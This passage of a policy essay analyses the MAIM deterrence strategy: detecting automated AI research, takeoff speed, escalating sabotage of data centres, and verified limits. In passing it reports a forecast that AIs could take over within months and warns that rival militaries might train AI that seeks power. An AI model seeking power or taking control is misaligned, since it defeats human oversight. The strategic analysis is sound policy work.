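assuming the attack would work. When p is 0.3, this is true whenever M is more than about 2.3 times E. A government that feared for its survival would surely think a missed recursion was more than 2.3 times as bad as a mistaken attack, at least if the attack was unlikely to start a war. It would therefore act on every alarm, knowing that most of them were false.

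These mistakes would also weaken deterrence. In the first row, a developer that attempts a recursion has an 80% chance of being flagged and one that doesn't has a 10% chance, so holding back lowers the risk by 70 percentage points. If a more nervous government flagged 95% of recursions but also 60% of harmless projects, developers would face more sabotage, and holding back would lower the risk by only 35 points, half as much as before.

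The 5% figure might be too low near the end of a race. If half of the suspect projects were real recursions, alarms from the same monitoring would be right about 89% of the time. So alarms would be most reliable when recursions were already common, which is the situation MAIM is meant to prevent.

Inspections would make monitoring more accurate, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, since the threat depends on a line that nobody can monitor until the inspections are in place. Spies can already gather some information, though, so a threat based on imperfect intelligence might win a little access, which would make the next threat better informed. But the earliest threats would rest on the worst information, when neither side had any experience of the other's reactions.

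### How long would a recursion take?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that Abecassis fears a recursion lasting days to weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Abecassis gives no figure in the MIRI essay, and writes only that some people find it plausible that a recursion could move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Arnold cites a short timescale, the "fast takeoff" of minutes, hours or days that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014.

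Hendrycks wrote on X that a recursion would probably take months and be "discernible and disruptable". In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja said most projections have it taking months to years, but they didn't name any. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A much faster one might catch China unawares, while the United States might never gain a decisive advantage in a much slower one.

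The forecasts of late 2026 mostly support Hendrycks and Khoja, though they point to the short end of that range. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. One simple model it cites, by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

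Other forecasters disagree about the date, but none of their forecasts is measured in days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

But they all count from late 2026, when people were still involved in the research. Hendrycks and Khoja's red line comes later, when AI research becomes fully autonomous. If full automation is six months away and superintelligence is a year away, other states have six months to respond after a rival crosses the line. If they take two months to notice, one to confirm and one to decide what to do, they still have two months for the sabotage itself. But with the tenfold speedup in the original paper's example, the rival would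 have made 40 months of ordinary progress in the four months before the sabotage began. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that there would be time to disrupt a recursion, but a slow response could still leave the rival with a large lead.

Forecasters can also be badly surprised. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. They now estimate that the speedup is at least that large. If specialists can be this wrong about three months of progress, an intelligence service should be cautious about any estimate of how long it has left to act.

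### Is "fully autonomous" still a visible boundary?

Hendrycks's red line, thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, already resembles ordinary work at the leading companies in several ways. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Companies also run thousands of AI agents at once on other tasks, such as mathematics. From outside, a data centre whose agents are doing mathematics looks much like one whose agents are designing a new model, since both use the same chips and a lot of electricity. The main remaining sign of fully automated research is the absence of people, which is hard to detect by satellite.

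The best evidence on how automated the research has become comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. The team studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

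METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explained that much of the evidence Anthropic had removed from the public version was open to several interpretations. METR had seen this evidence, but both its researchers and Anthropic's were still very unsure how to interpret it. A well-placed spy might see some of the same documents but would hardly understand them better than the people who wrote them.

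Anthropic has also found its own line difficult to apply. Informed people disagree about whether the company has crossed it, even though the line is numerical and the company has all the data. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it meets when AI is plausibly the cause of progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers also found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold,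 though they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Cotra's calculations show how far automation can go before it is complete. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. On that assumption, speeding up algorithmic progress two to three times takes about four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

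If Cotra is right, Anthropic's researchers do ten days' work in one. People still direct the work, so this isn't a recursion by the original paper's definition, which excludes "AI-assisted" research. But a rival government might still find it alarming, and would have to decide whether to wait until people no longer direct the research before acting.

People may leave the AI research process gradually. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a gradual path in which AI first speeds up programming and then works more and more independently. One professor expected companies to try to remove people from the process once people became the bottleneck. The researchers were split on whether regulatory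 red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured more transparency. Seventeen expected companies to increasingly keep their best research models to themselves, which would leave outsiders with less to observe.

A company could also keep a few people in place for appearances. Field and colleagues quote a statement from an international meeting of scientists in Beijing that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". One employee who approved each new model without understanding it would satisfy that rule, and would allow a government to deny that its research was fully autonomous.

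The line still has some merit. Mowshowitz agrees that self-improvement won't begin at one particular moment, but he finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest. American companies also reveal a lot about how close they are to that point. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement which said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. China could read that statement, and Anthropic's warning to investors, without spying. This public information is enough to justify opening talks, but a government choosing when to sabotage a particular project would need much more detail.

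The same vagueness led Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, to suggest a different kind of line. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei describes self-improvement as ranging from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement or understanding. AI can't yet build its own successor this way, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.

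Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time.

One clear advantage of a waiting period over "fully autonomous" as a red line is that nobody has to decide whether people are still in charge of the research. An inspector would need to know when training ended and what the company had used the model for since, but a foreign government without inspectors could see neither. Someone would also have to judge whether a model advances the frontier and whether a project is meant to improve capabilities or safety, which can be difficult when the same work does both.

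The wait would give rivals a little more time to notice a recursion. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, called the promise "lame" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

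Rivals might not find it reassuring either. In June, Anthropic published a report warning that AI could be improving itself within two years and calling on laboratories to slow down or pause. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an article from China's Fudan University, pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Readers in Beijing could take the warning as advertising or as evidence that AI would soon be improving itself.

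## Would sabotage stay limited?

A government that thinks its rival's AI development has gone too far has to decide how severely to sabotage it, and the rival then decides how severely to retaliate. MAIM works only if both stop well short of war. If any act of sabotage might start a war, few governments would dare to try it, and those that did would be taking the risk that MAIM is supposed to reduce.

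### How the ladder would limit a conflict

The original paper relies mainly on the escalation ladder to keep sabotage limited. If both governments know the steps and their order, each can recognise a cyberattack on an AI project as a protest against that project rather than the start of a war. The paper calls physical attacks on data centres "likely unnecessary", and building the data centres in remote places would save lives if such attacks happened anyway.

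In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja add that early sabotage can serve as a warning. They don't mention remote data centres or repeat the paper's claim that physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also argue that AI projects are vulnerable because large data centres can't easily go underground "to escape conventional kinetic attacks", which matters only if someone might bomb them. The reply therefore makes physical attacks a larger part of the threat than the paper did, but says less about how to contain them.

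Each step has its own reasons for staying limited and its own ways of getting out of hand.

| Step | Why it might stay limited | How it might spread |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Governments expect it even in peacetime | The target may take it for preparation for an attack |
| Covert sabotage | The target can ignore it without looking weak | The target may blame the wrong country |
| Open cyberattack | It need not kill anyone | It may also disrupt power, banking or military systems |
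| Physical attack on AI facilities | A remote site has few people nearby | The target may think a war has begun |
| Wider hostilities | Both countries still want to avoid nuclear war | The conflict is no longer only about AI |

The authors have some historical support. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in the Korean War. Washington knew, but both governments kept quiet because admitting it would have created pressure to widen the war. Covert sabotage of AI projects might stay limited in the same way, since a government that can pretend not to have noticed an attack doesn't have to respond. But being easy to ignore would also make the sabotage less useful as a warning.

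Nuclear powers have also attacked each other openly without going to all-out war. India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at each other for four days in May 2025 and then stopped. But within those four days, the targets expanded from what India called militant camps to air bases on both sides.

### Can an attack be both effective and limited?

Mowshowitz asked whether sabotage or physical attacks could "reliably work and also be limited to the AI realm". He thought firing missiles at many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war, perhaps almost automatically to nuclear war, although he noted that a successful strike doesn't always lead to escalation. Meeting both of his conditions at once is hard, because a minor cyberattack is unlikely to start a war but also unlikely to delay a large project for long. Destroying most of a country's data centres would cause a longer delay,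 but as Mazarr argues, that would take nuclear weapons.

China has a particular problem with physical attacks. Delaney points out that its long-range missiles don't seem able to carry out a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. American commanders would have about half an hour to decide whether the incoming missiles were nuclear, and they might assume they were. China's next step after cyberattacks and covert sabotage could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

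Building data centres in remote places would save lives if they were attacked, but an attack would still be serious. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so an attack on it may seem more serious than the attacker intended. Defense.info, a website on defence policy, warns that data centres doing both commercial and military work have become a liability, and that vulnerable sites are concentrated a few miles from the Pentagon. Remote siting also removes one reason not to attack, since a government that would never bomb a data centre in a city might be willing to bomb one in a desert.

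Blocking the supply of AI chips would be even harder to separate from wider conflicts. Many of the best chips come from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Rendall and colleagues also describe a danger in the covert steps that come first on the ladder. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which would make them more willing to fight.

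For MAIM to work, many rounds of sabotage would also have to stay limited. Suppose each successful attack delays a project by six months and has a 3% chance of starting a wider war. Delaying the project by five years would take ten attacks, with a 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, chance that at least one started a war. The real risk could fall over time as each government learned how the other reacts, or rise as the target lost patience. Either way, an attack that seems safe enough to try once may be too dangerous to keep repeating. *Against racing to AGI* calls the risk of escalation "a substantive downside of deterrence", but adds that racing also raises this risk.

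### Threatening the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat of retaliation can deter the saboteur too. They cite the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review, which they take to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Washington could strengthen the threat by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, while hardening its AI projects and hiding their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines and the escalation ladder.

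The second commenter under their post agreed that this was a "plausible though destabilizing" way for a state to escape MAIM, and called it "effective hardening". A threat of all-out retaliation protects an AI project as a bunker would, but a government can make the threat immediately, whereas a bunker takes years to build and gives rivals time to object. MAIM's advice against hardening would therefore have to cover such threats as well as physical defenses. But a government could hardly tell its voters that it wouldn't retaliate for an attack on their country.

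Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat as evidence that ambiguity can deter, since nobody has taken down the power grid. But if the threat protects the grid, it may also protect data centres, which Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes have long counted as critical infrastructure. The better the threat works, the less believable it is that China would sabotage a major American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja don't address this point, though they answer Wildeford and Delaney on several others.

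They could reply that the threat covers only the worst attacks. The 2018 review reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include major non-nuclear attacks on civilians or infrastructure. Spoiling a training run would fall far short of that, though a cyberattack that also blacked out a city might not. The United States could then deter attacks that black out cities without deterring those that only spoil training runs. In a version of this that political scientists call the stability–instability paradox, two countries that both fear nuclear war may feel freer to fight at lower levels.

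This would be a reasonable answer, but it works only for the less escalatory attacks. An American threat is most likely to prevent the attacks that are most likely to stop a project for long.

How far China would go depends on what it fears. Let s be the chance that an attack stops the American project, L the loss to China if the project succeeds, r the chance that the attack brings massive retaliation, and W the loss from the war that follows. Attacking is worthwhile if

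sL > rW

Suppose, with invented numbers, that W is 1,000 and L is 100, so American superintelligence would be bad for China but much less bad than nuclear war. A mild cyberattack with a 5% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of massive retaliation is worth 5 − 1, or +4. A missile strike with a 60% chance of success and a 10% chance of massive retaliation is worth 60 − 100, or −40. China would therefore launch the cyberattack but not the missile strike.

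Now suppose China thinks that American superintelligence would be as bad as nuclear war, so L is also 1,000. The cyberattack is worth +49 and the missile strike is worth +500. China might still try the cyberattack first, but if it failed, China would have a strong reason to use missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their existence. That fear makes their willingness to sabotage it believable, but it also makes it harder for them to stop at mild sabotage.

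It also weakens Wildeford and Delaney's counter-threat. In the second case, the chance of massive retaliation would have to be above 60% to deter the missile strike. China might doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to avenge data centres it had already lost. The counter-threat works best if China is only moderately worried about American AI, but then China also has less reason to attack.

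### What would the "sober next steps" be?

Hendrycks and Khoja don't say what "sober next steps" states should consider against a rival that hardens its project and ignores milder sabotage. The saboteur has already tried the milder steps, and those left on the original paper's escalation ladder are physical attacks and wider hostilities. The phrase could also cover sanctions or a ban on selling chips to the rival, but these work slowly, and the rival might finish its project first.

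The vagueness may be deliberate, because Hendrycks and Khoja defend strategic ambiguity. But they also say MAIM makes the escalation ladder clearer, and they leave it unclear where a misunderstanding would do the most harm. For example, a government deciding whether to refuse another inspection would want to know whether to expect sanctions or a bombing.

Hardening a project also increases the force an attacker needs to stop it. If a rival's project withstands mild sabotage, other states must choose between a much more dangerous attack and giving up. Sabotage is therefore hard to keep limited against the most determined states, which are the ones MAIM most needs to stop.

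### Iran as a precedent

Hendrycks and Khoja's example of preemption is Iran's nuclear programme, which its enemies kept trying to stop even though it was hardened against attack. In June 2025 the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant built inside a mountain at Fordow. American aircraft used their largest bunker-busting bombs. Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within about a day. When the reply came out three months later, in September 2025, this looked like good evidence that a country could attack a dangerous project without starting a long war.

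It is much weaker evidence now, because on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger war on Iran. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, describe the opening attack as aimed at Iran's military and senior leaders. The two governments may have had several reasons for the war, but these targets go well beyond a nuclear programme.

Iran attacked Amazon's data centres the next day. According to Brookings, Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. That reason had nothing to do with stopping an AI project. Mowshowitz had worried that a fight over data centres would spread to everything else, but here the wider war came first and then reached data centres in countries that had not started it.

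The war had many causes, so it doesn't prove that limited strikes lead to bigger ones. But the strikes of June 2025 didn't end the dispute.

The longer history of Iran's programme is more favourable to Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010. In 2015 it agreed to limits and inspections, the kind of outcome Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage will lead to, though economic sanctions probably did more to bring it about. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, further sabotage followed, and the conflict eventually escalated to open strikes and war. Mild sabotage can give governments years in which to negotiate, but they can still escalate if the agreement fails.

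### From Iran to China

Iran is a poor comparison for China because it has no nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear retaliation makes an American strike on China less likely, but it would also make one far more dangerous. The United States was also much stronger than Iran, whereas MAIM often requires a weaker country to stop a stronger one.

The Soviet Union's threats against China in 1969 are a closer match. After fighting broke out on the border between the two countries, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear facilities. China, which had only a small arsenal, agreed to border talks that autumn but kept its weapons and built more. The Soviet Union never carried out the attack. The episode suggests that such a threat can get a nuclear-armed country to negotiate without making it give up its programme.

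Americans and Chinese have begun to argue publicly about strikes on data centres. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of CNAS urged the US government to work out how and when it might step in to stop China from reaching AGI first. The measures he discussed ranged from diplomacy and espionage to cyber operations and military strikes, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) ("US think tank lists 'bombing China's AI data centres' as an option"). Stokes accepted that strikes could draw the two countries into all-out war.

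Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, responded on 5 September. He wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against the United States itself. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, which he called the country's final card.

This is the counter-threat that Wildeford and Delaney described, with China as the target instead of the United States. Hu said that he didn't want a war, and that deterrence works only if an attacker expects very severe consequences. Neither Hu nor Stokes speaks for a government, and officials from both countries were preparing for talks on AI safety at the time. But the exchange casts doubt on the idea that discussing the ladder will make a conflict easier to contain, because Stokes had offered a range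 of measures and Hu answered the most extreme one with a threat of war.

Another incident shows how quickly armed forces can move. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The incident did not involve sabotage of AI projects, and stopping the ship would not necessarily have led to war, despite Biddle's title. But an escalation ladder helps only if governments use the time between steps to reconsider, and in this case one faulty report was enough to start military preparations.

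### Who is most likely to attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios in RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one.

The second finding is awkward for MAIM, which mostly concerns countries that fall behind and sabotage the leader. A country that had just reached AGI might instead sabotage all its closest rivals. It would know that the technology worked, and it might have better cyberweapons and defences than they did. This would be a maiming attack by the paper's definition, but it would help to create the dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss sabotage as a way to stop a country from becoming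 dominant, and don't consider that it could also help one do so.

In the RAND study, the risk of attack depends on how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. According to a passage from it quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first.

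MAIM works only if leaders believe much the same things, because otherwise they would have little reason to sabotage anyone. So the probability of war may not stay low if MAIM becomes widely accepted. Clark saw a similar dilemma for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely.

The study adds that leaders might take the gamble if they thought force could save them from permanent defeat without starting a general war. If Hendrycks and his coauthors convinced governments that an escalation ladder would keep sabotage limited, those governments would be less afraid to try it, and the first attacks would come sooner.

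The RAND researchers would rather make attacks harder. If AGI requires enormous computing power, they recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no project depends on a few vulnerable sites. Hendrycks and his coauthors advise against this because such defences would protect a country making a bid for dominance. But they would also protect the countries behind the leader, whose projects a new AGI power might try to destroy first.

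## Are the alternatives worse?

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "our best option", which it could be even if it is dangerous. The risk of escalation is a decisive objection to MAIM only if governments have a safer alternative. The original paper considered and rejected three other strategies, while the reply mostly compares deterrence with a secretive race between heavily protected projects. Some critics think such a race might be no riskier than MAIM, and others would prefer a verified international limit.

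### The strategies the paper rejects

A hands-off strategy would lift all restrictions on AI companies, chips and models. Its supporters fear that rules would let China win, and they think that AI helps defenders more than attackers and that publishing powerful models therefore does little harm. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that attackers have the advantage in biology and in attacks on infrastructure. A new virus can spread before anyone develops a cure, and power and water companies can take years to repair flaws in their software. The attackers' advantage is a good reason to keep some models away from terrorists, but it doesn't show that great powers need to threaten each other's data centres.

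Under a voluntary moratorium, the major powers would stop developing AI, either immediately or when tests found a dangerous ability such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want exactly those abilities, and that nobody could check whether a rival had stopped. They expect each side to suspect the other of continuing in secret, and so to break any such treaty that isn't backed by force.

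The monopoly strategy is a government project to build superintelligence before anyone else, as a US congressional commission proposed in 2024. The paper's main objection is that China would detect the project and attack it, since waiting would mean accepting either American domination or the risk that the United States would lose control of the superintelligence. Another objection is that many of the project's researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

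The paper mentions a gentler version, an international consortium to lead AI development, but says only that policymakers have shown less interest in it. That isn't an argument against the idea. Rendall and colleagues do argue against it, saying that such plans face some of the obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy.

The paper's objection to a moratorium applies only to a voluntary halt that nobody can verify. Critics who want an international limit usually want inspections and penalties too, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope to end up with something similar. The two sides disagree mainly about whether threats of sabotage are the right way to achieve it.

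### Racing behind strong defences

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation. Such a race resembles Wildeford and Delaney's strategy of hardening, secrecy and threatened retaliation, which is attractive because the United States could still win. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic.

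Wildeford and Delaney judged this strategy not obviously riskier than MAIM, but they had in mind a poorly coordinated MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the strategy with a version of MAIM in which governments talk, inspect each other's data centres and escalate in steps. Both judgements could be right. The choice would then depend on how well the United States and China could coordinate, and if they could coordinate closely, they might not need to threaten each other.

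The best case for racing is that a country with a long lead could use part of it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could slow down at the critical moment to make its systems safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Delaney suggests that people who favour an American race should also look for ways to convince China that the United States doesn't plan to crush it. But that is difficult if the American projects are secret, because China would have to trust America's account of what they were doing.

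Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race defeats itself on its supporters' own assumptions. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and governments know it. But in that case, rivals will see an American project as a threat to their existence. Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war:

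- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing to build it, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- It hides how far it has got, which is unlikely to work for a project that needs so much equipment and electricity.
- Its rivals think they can win. The race would then be so close that nobody could spare any time for safety.

Wildeford and Delaney could add a fourth condition, that rivals are too afraid of retaliation to attack. Katzke and Futerman doubt that rivals would be, because an attacker might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war. A threat of massive retaliation is meant to remove that expectation, but a country that believed it was about to lose its independence might take the risk anyway.

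An American victory might not make the world more democratic either. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a system able to overpower foreign armies would have the same advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A project run quickly and in secret would also leave little room for public oversight.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* explains that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level before better ones replace them. Much safety research consists of testing models for danger, which is useful only if developers can stop when a test goes badly. Aschenbrenner answered that a healthy lead would let the United States stop, but by late 2026 its lead was only months.

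Hendrycks and Khoja therefore have a strong case against a secretive race. But deterrence looks best when compared with such a race, and their case doesn't show that MAIM is better than negotiating a limit without a doctrine of sabotage.

### A verified limit

Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced.

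In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

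The result depends on assigning such a low value to sole possession of superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* starts with numbers that a supporter of racing might choose, in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint only 3. With those numbers, a country should race no matter how much it trusts its rival. The paper then lowers the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone, and raises mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation has other benefits. Holding back is then the better choice if p is more than a third. All these numbers are illustrative, but they show that the two sides disagree about whether winning alone is better than nobody racing.

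Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model in which two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states' choices depend on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain they are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think it would be to lose control of it.

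If both governments think losing control would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest, even if the other doesn't. If they fear it somewhat less, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If they fear it less still and are nearly level, both race, because either could win by cutting corners. A government that is well ahead may pause while the other races to overtake it.

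MAIM is meant to stop either country from getting far ahead, but these results suggest that keeping two rivals level could make both more eager to race, unless they are very afraid of losing control. The model doesn't include sabotage, so it can't test MAIM directly. Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, and base their hopes on growing public and expert concern. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. An agreement would also require the Chinese government to be worried.

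Both governments would also have to accept the inspections. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm a rival's compliance may also reveal enough to threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a minor problem for an agreement on superintelligence, because the largest data centres are already visible to satellites and governments could keep their military AI elsewhere.

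They also assumed that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI development. This is harder to believe now that companies run thousands of AI agents on ordinary research. The threat of sabotage also makes inspections harder to accept, because a rival could use a detailed account of data centres to choose targets. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it complies, though they call this speculative.

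### Does deterrence lead to cooperation?

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They expect fear of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that can show its project is harmless is less likely to be attacked. The ability to disable a violator's project would make agreements enforceable. Without that ability, they argue, wary rivals would be unlikely to agree to halt development.

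The argument about enforcement is a good one. In the numbers that favour racing, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. Suppose that a country which keeps an agreement has a chance q of catching and disabling a rival that breaks it, and that both countries then end up with 2. Breaking the agreement while the other country keeps it is worth 4(1 − q) + 2q, or 4 − 2q, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if q is above 0.5. Keeping the agreement when the other country breaks it is now worth 2q instead of 0, and above the same threshold that is more than the 1 from racing too. Each country should then keep the agreement, whatever it expects the other to do.

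A country must catch a violator before it can disable it, so inspections and sabotage make each other more useful. If inspectors catch 90% of violations and sabotage works 60% of the time, q is 0.54, which is just enough to deter cheating. Without inspectors, if spies catch only half of the violations, q falls to 0.3 and cheating becomes worthwhile. The example leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war, and economic sanctions might deter some cheating more safely. But *Against racing to AGI* admits that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement, and Hendrycks and Khoja offer one.

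It is less clear how the process would start. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out its threat. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis suggests that a state could instead threaten targets unconnected with dangerous AI, which would require little knowledge of the rival's research. But this seems unprecedented, and states would have good reason to resist what amounts to blackmail.

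Abecassis's other suggestion is more practical. States could draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or at gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Outsiders can monitor both fairly well without the rival's help. But everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. The disadvantages have also grown since Abecassis wrote in April 2025, because companies have built many more large data centres and would now have to limit how they use them or shut some down.

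During the Cold War, satellites made the first step possible. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union checked on each other mainly by satellite, without sending inspectors to missile sites. They promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide what the satellites were meant to see. They didn't agree to regular inspections until 1987, in a treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles.

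This history supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that deterrence can begin with what each country can find out for itself and develop into shared verification. But shared verification took 15 years, and the threat was retaliation for a nuclear attack, not sabotage of a weapons programme. Satellites could also count missile launchers, but they can't tell whether people or AIs are doing the research inside a data centre. A first agreement on AI would therefore be easier to check if it limited the size of data centres than if it banned an intelligence recursion.

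Katzke and Futerman think promises alone would be too weak when a state's survival is at stake. They would use verification to establish some initial trust, which they expect to grow as each country sees the other keep the agreement. They doubt such an agreement would need much enforcement, because once leaders understood how dangerous a race was, the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough". Their position is close to MAIM, because the war they fear would start with one state attacking another's AI project. But they would leave the threat implicit, while Hendrycks and Khoja would spell out an escalation ladder and prepare to use it.

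That difference could affect whether cooperation follows. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that deterrence and cooperation might complement each other, since deterrence could provide more time to make AI safe and cooperation could help countries use that time well. But it also warns that deterrence could create enough hostility to prevent most cooperation. In a long standoff, governments might train their AI to outmanoeuvre an enemy, which could make the AI more inclined to seek power. The paper concludes that countries should pursue cooperation with determination, but that it is uncertain whether they should pursue deterrence.

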